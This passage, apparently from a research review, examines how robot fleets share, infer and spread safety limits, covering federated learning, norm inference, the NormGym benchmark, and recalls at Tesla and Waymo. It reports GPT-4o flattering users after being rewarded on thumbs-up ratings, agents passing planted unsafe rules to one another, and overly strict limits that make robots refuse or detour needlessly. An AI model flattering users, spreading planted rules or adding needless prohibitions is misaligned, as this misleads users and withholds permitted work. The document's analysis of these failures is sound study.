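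| Robots supplying data | Success at packing phones |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | 50.8% |
| 8 | 70.8% |
| 16 | 86.7% |
| 32 | 92.5% |
| 64 | 95.0% |
| 96 | 98.3% |

Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so larger fleets collected more data. With four or eight robots, the policy ended up worse than it started, perhaps because such small fleets didn't produce successful examples for every kind of failure. The policies trained with the largest fleets succeeded in 93.3% to 99.2% of trials on the five tasks. Six people who controlled the robots remotely succeeded in 75% of their trials.

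These results show that a policy can work on machines that contributed nothing to it. But the machines were all the same model, and Yu and colleagues leave fleets of different models to future work.

### What a stop leaves behind

The aim of the training is to maximise

J(θ) = E[ y(τ) ]

where θ stands for the policy's parameters, τ is a run, and y is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. The formula has no separate term for limits. During the 96-robot run, operators were also monitoring safety, but the paper describes no special label for a run that somebody stopped because it was dangerous.

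If an operator marks such a run as a failure, the policy doesn't copy it and trains more on successful stretches that look like the seconds before the stop. The extra weight on those stretches shrinks by 12% with every later failure for which the system finds matches, so less than 8% of it is left after 20 such failures. If the stop is instead recorded as a robot fault that ends the control program, the system discards the unfinished run and the stop doesn't affect training.

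The extra practice could even reinforce the behavior a user wanted to prevent. Suppose a user stops a tea robot above a laptop. The system looks for successful runs that resemble the last few seconds. If other robots have carried tea over laptops without anyone objecting, those runs count as successes and will probably be the closest matches. The policy would then get more practice at carrying tea over laptops. The researchers didn't test this case, but it follows from judging runs only by their outcome and matching them by appearance.

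Limits influence the training when engineers include them in the definition of success. A robot arranging flowers fails if it moves the vase by more than 2 cm, and one assembling the stool fails if it pokes the table. The policy never copies a run that breaks either rule, as long as the operator notices the violation. But the definition can also penalise caution. In three of the five tasks, a robot fails if it makes no progress for more than eight seconds, so a robot that waited ten seconds for a child to move away would fail. Even with a good definition, the policy only learns to imitate acceptable runs, and nothing in it blocks an unacceptable action.

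Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Task Interactive Robot Fleet Learning with Visual World Models*, keep more of the information in each intervention. Their system, Sirius-Fleet, labels the moments before each takeover as failures and trains a classifier for each task to recognise them. While a robot works, another network predicts what its cameras will show next, and the classifier checks these predictions for signs of failure. If it finds any, or if a second detector finds the scene unfamiliar, the system calls a person, who watches and can take over. With human help, the robots succeeded in more than 95% of runs, in simulation and on real arms.

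Because the classifier is separate from the policy, it could pass on a warning even if the policy had learned nothing from the takeover. But it only calls for help and doesn't forbid any action, so it protects people only if somebody answers. It also treats every takeover as a sign of failure, although Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people often step in because the robot isn't making progress. The experiments used one type of arm and five operators, and Liu and colleagues say larger studies with more varied people are still needed.

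### One home in 50

Recordings from a home show the people who live there and their belongings, so owners may refuse to share them. Federated learning avoids this. The server sends the current policy to every site, each site trains it on its own recordings and returns the changes, and the server combines them. The standard method, federated averaging, gives each site a weight in proportion to how much data it has:

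θ_new = θ_old + (n₁/n) · Δ₁ + (n₂/n) · Δ₂ + … + (n_K/n) · Δ_K

θ stands for the policy's parameters, and K is the number of sites. Δ₁ is the change from site 1, n₁ is the number of training samples there, and n is the total for all sites.

To see what happens to a rare override, suppose 50 homes have equal amounts of data and a single number in the policy decides the robot's route. The robot carries tea over the laptop if the number is negative and goes around it if the number is positive. The number starts at −1. In one home, the user keeps taking over near the laptop, so training there raises the number by 2, to +1. The outcome depends on what the robots in the other 49 homes learn.

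- If they have no relevant recordings, they leave the number alone. The average change is 2/50 = 0.04, so the number becomes −0.96. Every robot still carries tea over laptops, including the one in the home that objected. If the same thing happens in every round, the distance to +1 shrinks by 2% each time, and the number becomes positive after 35 rounds.
- If they have recordings of tea crossing laptops without trouble, training there brings the number back to −1 in every round. The average is then (49 × (−1) + 1) / 50 = −0.96, and it stays there however many rounds follow.

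Weighting the average by how much data each home supplies can make this worse. If the household that objected uses its robot only a tenth as much as the others, its share of the average falls from 2% to 0.2%.

A real policy has up to billions of parameters, and it may learn to behave differently in one home if it can tell that home apart from the others in the camera images. Pooling the recordings wouldn't make the override less rare either, but an engineer with access to them could find it, ask the user about it and give it more weight in training. In federated learning, the server receives only changes to parameters, which don't reveal whether a user was protecting a child or had grabbed the wrong arm.

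### What averaging does to real arms

*An Empirical Study and Open Testbed for Federated Fine-Tuning* (Duan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compared federated training with training on pooled data, using three large pretrained models that turn camera images and written instructions into arm movements. In simulation, each of eight sites had demonstrations of five tasks, and the researchers tested the resulting policies on all 40 tasks. They also had real arms stack coloured cubes at two and then three sites.

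| Model and setting | Success with pooled data | Success with federated training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, simulated | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| GR00T N1.7, simulated | 96.75% | 91.0% |
| SmolVLA, simulated | 90.0% | 75.25% |
| π0.5, real arms at two sites | 70.8% | 55.0% |
| π0.5, real arms at three sites | 67.8% | 43.3% |

The researchers attribute the differences in simulation to earlier training. SmolVLA was trained on about 100 hours of robot data, and π0.5 on more than 10,000. A model with less earlier training has to change more at each site, so the eight copies become less alike and their average works less well.

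On the real arms, even π0.5 did much worse with federated training. All the arms were SO-101s, a cheap open-source design, but their calibrations and their operators' habits differed. At two of the sites, the recorded commands for rolling the wrist were about 102 degrees apart, with no overlap. The federated policy usually reached the right cube but then couldn't grip it firmly or place it accurately. Averaging could similarly make a limit less precise when that limit depends on an exact distance. Arms of different designs would presumably need a common way of describing movements before averaging made sense.

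One result is indirect evidence that averaging removes what only one site teaches. When the researchers swapped the positions of objects in the simulated tasks, π0.5 succeeded 43.25% of the time after federated training and 22.5% after pooled training. They suggest that the pooled policy had memorised where the objects were, while averaging kept what the eight sites had in common and cancelled the rest. This would be an advantage with layouts, but it could also remove an override taught in only one home.

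Other ways of combining the changes may not help. Duan and colleagues tried two alternatives with π0.5 in simulation, and both did slightly worse than plain averaging. One penalises a site for moving away from the shared policy, which would make one home's unusual limit even harder to learn. In *Co-VLA*, Li, Er and colleagues (2026) bring the sites' models to a consensus and report results comparable to those with pooled data. But a policy can match another's success rate and still have lost a limit that matters in only one home.

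A site can also keep part of the model private. This raised SmolVLA's success rate from 75.25% to 85.75% when each site's version was tested on that site's own five tasks. A home could store its override in the private part, but then the override would never leave that home. The shared part alone failed every task, so it would be useless to a new robot.

A robot maker can avoid this by using federated learning for skills and sending limits separately as written rules. A rule from one home in 50 then arrives complete, although someone still has to decide whether the robots in the other 49 homes should follow it.

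## Picking up limits by watching other agents

A robot can also learn a limit without being sent it, by watching other agents. If the robots in a café always go around laptops when carrying hot drinks, a new robot can notice the detours, and also when somebody tells one of the others off. Unlike direct copying, this works between robots that share no software or file format, but the new robot has to infer the limit.

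### The short cut that nobody takes

An agent that passes up a clear gain is probably obeying a limit. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turn this idea into a calculation. They assume that the observer knows the task reward R, and that an agent is more likely to choose a trajectory ξ if it earns more:

P(ξ) = exp(R(ξ)) / Z

Z is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories available to the agent. A limit removes some of them from the sum, which makes the remaining ones more probable. The method searches for the limit that removes as much probability as possible without removing any observed trajectory.

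Suppose the direct route over a laptop is worth one point more than the detour. A robot with no limit would take the detour with probability 1 / (1 + e) = 0.27, while a robot with the limit would always take it. If the newcomer initially gives the limit a probability of 0.05, Bayes' rule gives this result after one detour:

0.05 × 1 / (0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.27) = 0.16

The probability rises to 0.42 after the second detour and 0.97 after the fifth. If the direct route were worth three points more than the detour, two detours would raise it to 0.96, because a robot with no limit would rarely give up so much.

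Agents that obey a prohibition often do nothing noticeable, but an observer who knows the shorter route can spot a detour. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) uses such detours because violations are too rare to learn from when most agents comply. The program works out an agent's goal, generates other plans that would reach it, and notes anything in those plans that no agent ever does. If travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could pass through London but never do, the program considers a ban on London as a possible norm. In the basic version, a single traveller who passes through London permanently rules out that norm. Scobee and Sastry's method has the same weakness, so one careless robot could prevent a newcomer from learning the laptop rule.

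### Reading a limit from a swerve

One observation can be enough if the observer knows how the other robot enforces its limits. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Safety Filtering*, consider two robots carrying furniture, only one of which knows about an obstacle. Each robot has a safety filter, a program that changes the planner's chosen action as little as possible to keep the robot within its limits. For a round obstacle of radius r, the margin h is the squared distance to its centre minus r². The filter requires that

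h(next step) ≥ (1 − γ) · h(now)

so the robot may use up at most a share γ of its margin in one step. The smallest change that satisfies this pushes the robot directly away from the obstacle, which gives the observer the direction. The distance follows because the two sides are exactly equal whenever the filter has to step in.

For example, let r be 10 cm and γ be 0.5. The robot in front heads straight for something the observer can't see, brakes, and covers only 20 cm in this step. If x is its distance from the obstacle's centre afterwards, then

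x² − 10² = 0.5 × [ (x + 20)² − 10² ]

The only positive solution is x = 50, so the centre is 50 cm ahead.

Nguyen and colleagues prove that one observation identifies the limit, at least among similar candidates, under three conditions. The filter must be changing the action at that moment. The robot must be able to move in at least as many independent directions as the limit has unknown numbers. A change in any of those numbers must change the direction or strength of the filter's push. If the limit is a circle of known radius, only one candidate fits the observation.

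A swerve is harder to interpret when the robots must also stay a set distance apart, because either the obstacle or the spacing requirement could have caused it. The observer then has one more unknown than it has equations. It starts from the answer it would get if only the obstacle mattered, and improves it with Newton's method, a standard way of solving equations step by step. The researchers prove that the method settles on an answer if the penalty for moving away from the starting guess is large enough. The proof doesn't guarantee that the answer is the true obstacle, but in their test the method found the obstacle from most starting guesses.

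In 100 simulated runs with two or three obstacles each, the robots discovered 90% of the obstacles and averaged 0.1 collisions per run. With a replacement filter that reacted only at the obstacle's edge, they discovered 19% and averaged 5.6 collisions, mainly because the uninformed robot had often hit the obstacle before its partner reacted. A robot that slows down early therefore gives its neighbours more useful information as well as more room.

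The researchers also connected two four-legged Unitree Go2 robots with a rope. Only the rear robot knew about the obstacles, but the front robot inferred them in time, both when it had to go around an object and when it had to pass through a gap between two walls.

The method needs a lot of shared knowledge. The observer must know what the other robot would have done without its filter, and which robot is currently acting on private information. In the hardware tests, cameras around the room tracked both robots, and each robot could read the other's filtered action directly. A café robot wouldn't have any of this information about a robot from another maker.

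### Sixty-eight possible rules

A newcomer to a group can combine evidence from everyone it watches. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024), each agent assumes that the others follow a shared set of rules while pursuing their own interests. The agents play a Markov game, in which several agents act in the same world and each has its own reward. They gather apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. The possible rules include prohibitions, such as not taking apples from someone else's land, and obligations, such as cleaning the river.

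The learner works as follows:

1. It starts with a list of 68 possible rules and gives each a probability of 0.05.
2. For each rule, it plans what the other agents would do if that were the only rule. This gives every action a value Q, which is lower if the action breaks the rule.
3. It treats an action's probability under the rule as proportional to exp(Q), and uses Bayes' rule to update the rule's probability after seeing what the others did.
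4. It obeys every rule whose probability reaches 0.95.

Because breaking a rule only lowers Q, a single violation weakens a rule without eliminating it.

The learner watched three experienced agents that followed five rules. After 300 steps, it had learned 83% of the rules on average. It did worst on a farmer's duty to pay a cleaner in apples, which reached an average probability of only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner to pay and often failed, so the learner tended to conclude that the duty didn't exist.

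According to Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, methods without explicit rules need millions of steps. But their own learner had a big advantage because it had a model of the world, could see every agent's actions, and began with a list of possible rules that included the right ones.

The learner also adopted far too many rules. Only 32% of them were among the five that the experienced agents followed, and this fell to 6% when the agents followed just one. Some of the extra rules overlapped with real ones, and because the learner updated each rule separately, it couldn't discount a rule when another already explained the behaviour. Others prohibited things that never happened. The experienced agents kept the river clean, so the learner never saw anyone move while the river was more than 55% dirty, and inferred that moving was forbidden then. Similarly, a café robot that has never seen a colleague carry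 soup past the till might conclude that soup isn't allowed there.

### Newcomers and rules that nobody taught

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested whether rules outlast the agents that first follow them. They gave six agents limited lifespans and replaced each one that died with a newcomer that knew no rules. A ban on taking too many apples survived even when agents lived for only 50 steps, but the obligations faded even when agents lived for 600. Each obligation applied to just two of the six agents, so newcomers had few examples to watch. The agents also resampled which rules to follow every ten steps, and often abandoned a duty halfway through. These results are encouraging for limits, because limits are prohibitions and every robot in a room may be following them at once.

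Agents can also come to sustain a rule that nobody taught them. In another experiment, three learners had no experienced agent to watch, so each tried out a random selection of rules. When one happened to follow a rule, the others saw behaviour that fitted it, raised its probability and followed it more often themselves. The groups converged on shared rules without any punishment, partly because the researchers had built the agents to want to comply. Many of the rules were useless. In what appear to be six of the 13 runs, the agents settled on a ban on moving while facing east. (The paper prints the figure as 0.46%, but six out of 13 is 46%.)

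### Punishment as evidence

A sanction is a show of approval or disapproval, such as a telling-off, and it is more direct evidence of a limit than a detour is. In *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021), software agents could zap each other with a punishing beam. Each agent trained a classifier to predict which behaviour the group would punish, using a public record of every time one agent could have zapped another. The agent then received a bonus for punishing when its classifier predicted disapproval, and a penalty for punishing otherwise.

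In one game, berries grew faster if most of them were the same colour. Half of the agents preferred red berries and half preferred green. Groups with the classifier agreed on a colour more often and earned more, but some settled on blue, which none of their members preferred. If a few agents happened early on to plant blue and punish others, the classifiers learned to predict this punishment and the agents kept enforcing the choice of blue. A newcomer that sees consistent punishment can therefore infer that a norm exists, but not that it benefits anyone.

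In a second game, the agents did better with the full public record than when they learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves. For robots, a shared log of stops could serve as this record. The researchers also had to freeze the classifiers after 50 million steps. When the classifiers kept learning in the second game, the group's earnings rose and then collapsed. The cause may be the kind of forgetting that Saunders and colleagues saw in Pong, since the classifiers get no more examples of misbehavior once it stops.

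A sanction also reveals something about whoever gives it. *What people learn from punishment* models observers as updating their beliefs about the norm and the punisher at the same time. A customer who shouts at a robot for passing a laptop may be enforcing a café rule or just be in a bad mood.

### A newcomer in a simulated café

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026) conjectures that newcomers to a group will adopt its norms by observing sanctions. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NormGym*, tested how well current models do this. A newcomer spends 200 steps in a simulated café with five to nine other agents. Whenever an agent breaks a hidden norm, a red cross appears on that agent for one step. At least one of the other agents doesn't know the norm and so tends to break it. The 50 norms are deliberately arbitrary, so a model can't rely on prior knowledge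 of cafés.

The newcomer then carries its final description of the norm into new episodes. It succeeds only if it completes its task without a single violation, and the shortest route always breaks the norm. The table shows success rates in the café, by type of norm:

- Access norms restrict which places or doors agents may use.
- Procedure norms restrict how or when they move, for example only on even-numbered turns.
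- Coordination norms set the shape of a queue.
- Allocation norms decide who gets a shared resource, for example by assigning seats according to shirt colour.

| Newcomer | All norms | Access | Procedure | Coordination | Allocation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 69.4% | 48.5% | 66.7% | 30.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 69.4% | 45.5% | 20.8% | 48.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 36.1% | 0% | 37.5% | 15.2% |
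| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 100% | 84.8% | 91.7% | 84.8% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88% | 100% | 100% | 88% | 67% |

Four smaller open models scored between 0% and 3.3%. The human figures cover 25 of the norms and count only the best performance on each, so they show that the tasks are solvable but don't show how well a typical person would do. Li and colleagues didn't test GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, the top two scorers on the household benchmark *LUDIUS*.

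GPT-5.6 Sol did twice as well when it was told the norm, so its main difficulty was working out the norm. The three strongest models had different weaknesses. Opus 5 did worst on allocation, GPT-5.6 Sol did worst on queues, and Gemini 3.1 Pro never succeeded on procedure. Opus 5 did almost as well in places it hadn't seen before (51.3%), so what it learned didn't depend on one floor plan.

The models learned mostly from their own punishments, less from seeing others punished, and hardly at all from seeing others comply. GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly believed that agents had to keep away from those with a different shirt colour. It saw other agents break this rule 173 times without punishment, but dropped it only after being punished itself. The set-up may partly explain this. The appendix describes a memory of the last ten steps that recorded whether the newcomer had been punished, but doesn't mention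 a similar record for the other agents.

Like Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner, the models also invented rules. In Opus 5's final descriptions, 43% of the rules were spurious, such as keeping out of areas that nobody had restricted. Training a small model on similar norms raised its success from 0% to 13.7%, but it still learned almost nothing from watching others. Robots using these models in a real café would often have to break a norm themselves before learning it, which could be dangerous when the norm involves hot drinks or children.

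### Norm, inability or private preference

An agent may take a detour for reasons other than a norm. In Scobee and Sastry's example, a car never goes above 100 km/h because of a speed limit, and never accelerates faster than 4 m/s² because its engine can't. Their method treats both as constraints, but only the speed limit should apply to another car with a stronger engine. A café robot might likewise avoid laptops because its arm is too short to reach over them.

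*Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how to recognise physical inability. A robot may leave out an action because it can't do it or because the task doesn't require it. When two robots carry something together, the stronger one may also hide its partner's limitation by compensating for it. The observer therefore watches how both robots move. In simulations with two fixed arms carrying a beam, this roughly halved the error in the inferred limits compared with watching only the impaired arm. When the observer then took over as the partner on new tasks, it succeeded 85% of the time, compared with 89% when given the true limits and 0% when it ignored them. But the observer already knew that any limitation was physical, and chose from 172 candidates.

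Private preferences are harder to rule out as an explanation for what other agents do. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that behaviour leaves both rewards and constraints ambiguous, and that inferring the two together makes the problem much worse. Whether a behaviour reflects a constraint or a preference affects what a newcomer should do. In Li, Britvan and Tomasello (2021), *Young children conform more to norms than to preferences*, children aged three and a half helped set up a tea party. They gave up their own choice of items more often when told that the alternative was the norm than when told that it was someone's personal preference.

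Watching more robots helps more than watching one robot for longer. Suppose one robot in five has a private habit of avoiding laptops, and the other numbers are the same as in the first example (a one-point gain and a starting probability of 0.05). Five detours by the same robot raise the probability of a norm to only 0.21, because a private habit would explain all five. One detour by each of five robots raises it to 0.81.

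That calculation assumes that the five robots detour for separate reasons. If they all run the same maker's policy, a single owner's correction could have caused all five detours, and the newcomer learns little more from the five robots than it would from one.

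## How a mistaken limit spreads

Robots that run the same policy also share its mistakes. If the maker of the tea robot sends a wrong limit to 10,000 homes, the damage depends largely on how soon somebody notices, which depends on how the limit is wrong.

### Too lax, too strict or out of place

Suppose the limit that reaches the fleet covers only open laptops, because the laptop was open when the user pushed the arm. This limit is too lax, and eventually a robot will spill tea on a closed laptop. The owner will complain, and the maker will have the time, place and a recording of the spill to help investigate it.

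Suppose the limit covers anything electronic, so the robots also go around lamps and radios. This limit is too strict, but nothing gets spilled and nobody complains. Safe deliveries past a lamp would show that the detours are needless, but the limit prevents those deliveries. If a detour takes four seconds and a robot makes five of them a day, each household loses 20 seconds a day, which few people would notice, but the whole fleet loses about 56 hours a day.

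People notice a strict limit much sooner if it makes the robot refuse a request. A café robot that won't put a cup down on a narrow table will probably annoy someone within the hour. Strict limits last when the robot can still do the job another way.

A strict limit can also produce evidence that seems to support it. If the maker retrains the policy on recordings from the fleet, those recordings will contain thousands of detours around lamps and no direct deliveries. A new robot that learns by watching the others would see the same pattern and might infer a ban, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner did with the dirty river.

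A limit can also be right in the home where someone taught it and wrong in another. If a child is sleeping to the right of the laptop, a user who steers the mug to the left teaches the robot a good limit for that room. In a second home, where the child sleeps on the left, the same limit makes the robot carry hot tea over the child. The harm is visible in the second home, but the person who could explain the limit lives in the first, where it works. If the maker tests the limit in the first home, it will pass.

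### What sharing does to an error rate

Suppose 1% of the items that people teach robots are wrong. A robot that learns one item a day from its owner gains one wrong item every 100 days on average. A robot that receives 1,000 shared items a day, as in Scheutz's estimate for a connected fleet, gains about 10 wrong items a day, along with 990 correct ones.

The number of wrong items in use depends on how long each one lasts. If the maker finds and withdraws every wrong item after three days, each robot has about 10 × 3 = 30 of them at any time. If instead half are too lax and last three days, while half are too strict and last 300, then once the store has been running for 300 days each robot has 5 × 3 = 15 lax items and 5 × 300 = 1,500 strict ones. Almost all the mistakes still in use are then needless prohibitions, even though people made both kinds of mistake equally often. Most of these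 prohibitions would do little harm individually, but 1,500 could make a robot so awkward that its owner wants to switch the limits off.

Sharing also changes how errors are distributed among robots. Suppose one limit has a 1% chance of being too lax, and a robot with the lax version spills tea once every 1,000 days on average. The table shows what happens in a fleet of 10,000 robots if the fault takes three days to discover.

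| | Each robot learns the limit separately | All robots receive one copy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robots with the lax version | About 100 | None (99% chance) or all 10,000 (1% chance) |
| Spills in three days | 0.3 | None, or 30 if the copy is wrong |
| Average spills over many such limits | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The average harm is the same with or without sharing, but a shared limit concentrates the harm in a few bad episodes, which a maker who looked only at averages would miss. This may not matter much for spilled tea, but it matters more if the harm is serious, or if many robots fail on the same day and there aren't enough people to deal with them.

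Sharing makes a lax limit easier to discover. A single robot with this fault would take almost three years to spill anything, and its owner might blame bad luck. A fleet would spill ten drinks on the first day, all in the same way, and one update could then correct every robot. Until that update, the fleet would spill another ten drinks each day.

However, the maker can no longer find errors by comparing robots. If three robots learn a limit separately, each with a 1% chance of error, the chance that at least two are wrong is only 0.03%, so a maker who follows the majority will rarely go wrong. A disagreement also shows that something needs checking. If all three robots received the same copy, the chance that they are all wrong is 1%, and they will agree whether the copy is right or not. Errors that tend to occur together are called correlated errors.

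Robots can make the same errors even if they never share anything. If all robot arms of one model lack the same feature, they may all learn the same false rule through the unintended learning that Bobu and colleagues studied. Comparing the arms would then make that rule look well supported.

### False beliefs in written memory

Experiments on software agents that keep written notes show how one wrong note affects later behaviour. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put 13 copies of an agent running on the language model Claude Opus 4.7 on separate copies of a simulated island for 30 hours. The agents could climb, jump, and carry, place or throw a few objects, and had no assigned task. The island and the model's working context reset every hour, so the agents could carry knowledge forward only in text files.

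The researchers then gave each agent four one-hour tasks and compared the results with those of 13 agents that had no notes. Experience usually helped. Agents with notes got an average of 10.3 objects onto the island's highest point, compared with 3.5 for the others. But when the task was to build the tallest possible tower, two of the agents with notes managed only four blocks, fewer than any agent without notes.

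Agent 7, one of the weakest builders, had written, wrongly, that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. The researchers erased every mention of this belief and ran the edited agent five times on each task. Its towers were significantly taller than the unedited agent's.

Agent 7's note worked like an overly strict limit, because an agent that avoids placing blocks gets few chances to learn that placing works. Another agent recorded as a fact that a rock on the island couldn't be placed, and discovered the mistake only because it tried again at a greater height. The agents rarely deleted anything from their files, so an error could last for the rest of the run.

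A true note could also do harm. Agent 1 had discovered that a block flies much higher if the agent throws it in mid-jump. Without this note, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the highest point. But it did better without the note when the task was to get as many objects as possible up there, probably because it went back to placing them, which is slower but more reliable. Checking whether the note was true would not have revealed that the technique didn't suit this task.

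The false beliefs differed from agent to agent, and some agents had none. Cloos and colleagues therefore suggest that agents could reduce such errors by sharing their discoveries and beliefs. This could work if the agents compare notes first, because an agent that has stacked blocks by placing them can contradict agent 7. If someone simply copied agent 7's file to the other 12, the disagreement that could have exposed the error would be gone. Agents can also spread errors that someone has introduced deliberately. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents passed unsafe practices to one another, including planted rules.

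### Lessons that lose their conditions

Some wrong lessons start out as correct observations. *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on tasks that each model had already failed three times. These included simulated household chores, online shopping and other work with websites and software tools. After each failure, the agent reviewed the attempt and stored what it had learned, without being told that it had failed or why.

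The researchers then read the stored lessons and traced how each had gone wrong. The table shows the percentage of updates with each type of error in the household tasks, for a medium-sized open model and a stronger commercial one. Both models stored their lessons by changing the software around them. The examples come from several kinds of task, and one update can contain more than one error.

| Error | Example | Qwen3.5-27B | GPT-5.6 Sol |
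| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crediting something that contributed to the failure | Treating an exhaustive search that used up the budget as a good strategy | 29.9% | 21.2% |
| Blaming the wrong cause | Taking the filters on the wrong category page as a sign of having reached the right one | 38.6% | 31.0% |
| Dropping a condition or becoming too certain | "Go back before a new search" becomes "always go back from a results page" | 31.5% | 25.7% |
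| Giving a harmful instruction | Handing a problem over after three failed explanations, even when repairs are still possible | 36.2% | 23.9% |

Dropping a condition matters especially when robots share the limit. "Keep a full mug away from the laptop" can easily become "keep mugs away from the laptop", and the new sentence looks as authoritative as the old one. The owner who gave the correction might notice the change, but the other 9,999 owners can't compare the two versions because they never heard the original.

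Even correct lessons often failed to help on new tasks. Zhao and colleagues checked the lessons by hand and kept only the correct ones. In all five combinations of model and task, the agents did slightly better at the tasks they had originally failed. But in four of the five, they did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons. A robot maker could wrongly conclude that a limit is ready for other homes after replaying the scene in which a user gave the correction and seeing the robot behave well.

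The error rates are probably higher than they would be for robots that people correct in words. The tests used tasks that the models consistently failed, and the agents had no human feedback. Someone who says "not over the laptop" gives part of the explanation that these agents had to guess. A stop with no explanation gives much less, because the robot still has to work out the cause, the step where both models made the most errors in these tasks. Telling the agents their scores improved their understanding of the failures but did little for new tasks. Learning from successful attempts helped more.

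### Approval ratings and a flattering chatbot

Human feedback helped spread a fault in a well-documented case involving a chatbot rather than a robot. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI's early assessment was that this reward and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

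OpenAI already had a rule against flattery in its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. But in training, the rule was only one of several influences on the reward, so approval could outweigh it, as speed outweighed the penalty in the tea example. If owners give a thumbs up whenever their tea arrives quickly, a maker who adds those ratings to the reward could gradually reduce the distance its robots keep from laptops, even though no owner approved of a spill.

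The standard evaluations before the release looked good, but none of those used to decide on releases measured flattery. OpenAI also tried the model on a small group of users, who seemed to like it. That trial was badly suited to detecting the flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that had contributed to the fault. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

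OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It was watching closely, and every user of the model could see the fault, but the company still needed about three days to recognise that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions on Sunday night. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This could have happened even if every user had given honest, careful feedback. Users rate an answer when they read it, but if the answer encourages an impulsive plan, the harm may come later. OpenAI wrote in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A robot's owner is in a similar position when they approve a delivery that went well only by luck.

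### The same driving fault in thousands of cars

Fleets of cars show how a fault spreads among physical machines. The faults in the recalls below came from design decisions and software problems, not from human feedback, but a wrong limit behaves in much the same way after the update, whatever its source. Carmakers report such faults to the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

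From October 2020, Tesla deliberately let cars with a test version of its driver-assistance software roll through junctions where every driver has to stop, at up to 5.6 miles per hour, a limit that was too lax. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists the conditions, which included good visibility and no relevant cars, cyclists or pedestrians nearby. Tesla decided to disable the function in January 2022, after two meetings with the regulator, and the recall covered 53,822 cars.

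Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries from the rolling stops. A lax limit can therefore last as long as a strict one if breaking the proper limit seldom causes visible harm. A tea robot that passes too close to laptops may go for months without a spill, and its owner may conclude that the distance is safe.

In 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis applied a sensible rule in the wrong situation. The cars should avoid blocking priority vehicles, including school buses, but they should also stay stopped while a school bus has its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a bus, determined that they might be blocking it or another priority vehicle, and drove on while the bus's stop signals were still active.

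The cars already had the rule about priority vehicles when the trouble began. A software release in August changed how they predicted what other road users would do, and the cars then sometimes wrongly determined that they were in the way. So a shared limit can become mistaken without anyone editing it, if an update to another part of the software changes when the limit applies. A tea robot with a correct rule about laptops could fail in the same way after an update to the program that recognises laptops.

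All 3,067 cars in the recall had the fault. Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September, and media reports led the regulator, NHTSA, to open an investigation on 17 October, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo installed new software in November. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions from the fault. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that a year later the regulator began to examine whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. An inadequate fix, like the original fault, affects every car that receives it.

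In one of the later incidents, on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote worker whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. The mistake sent one car past one bus, but thousands of cars could have repeated it at other stops if a system had stored the answer as a lesson and shared it.

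Within hours of each other on 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars also drove between cones into closed freeway lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes this to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, failed to recognise the construction zone, or both. If seven human drivers made this mistake in one day, their errors would be less likely to share a single cause. In a fleet with a shared fault like this, seeing another of its cars drive through the cones would be no evidence that the lane is open.

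The recall covered 3,871 cars, and all of them had new software by the end of June. Between 1 October and 9 November, Waymo's cars had 11 more closed-lane incidents, none of which caused a collision or an injury. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that California banned the cars from its freeways and that Waymo then stopped freeway trips across the country. A new recall covered its whole fleet of 4,488 cars.

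Waymo has in effect replaced a limit that was too lax with a much stricter one. A car that never uses a freeway can't enter a closed freeway lane, so the new limit should prevent these incidents. But ordinary trips no longer provide evidence of whether the software can handle such lanes, so Waymo will need to get that evidence another way before it can safely relax the limit.

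## Testing a limit before sharing it, and withdrawing it afterwards

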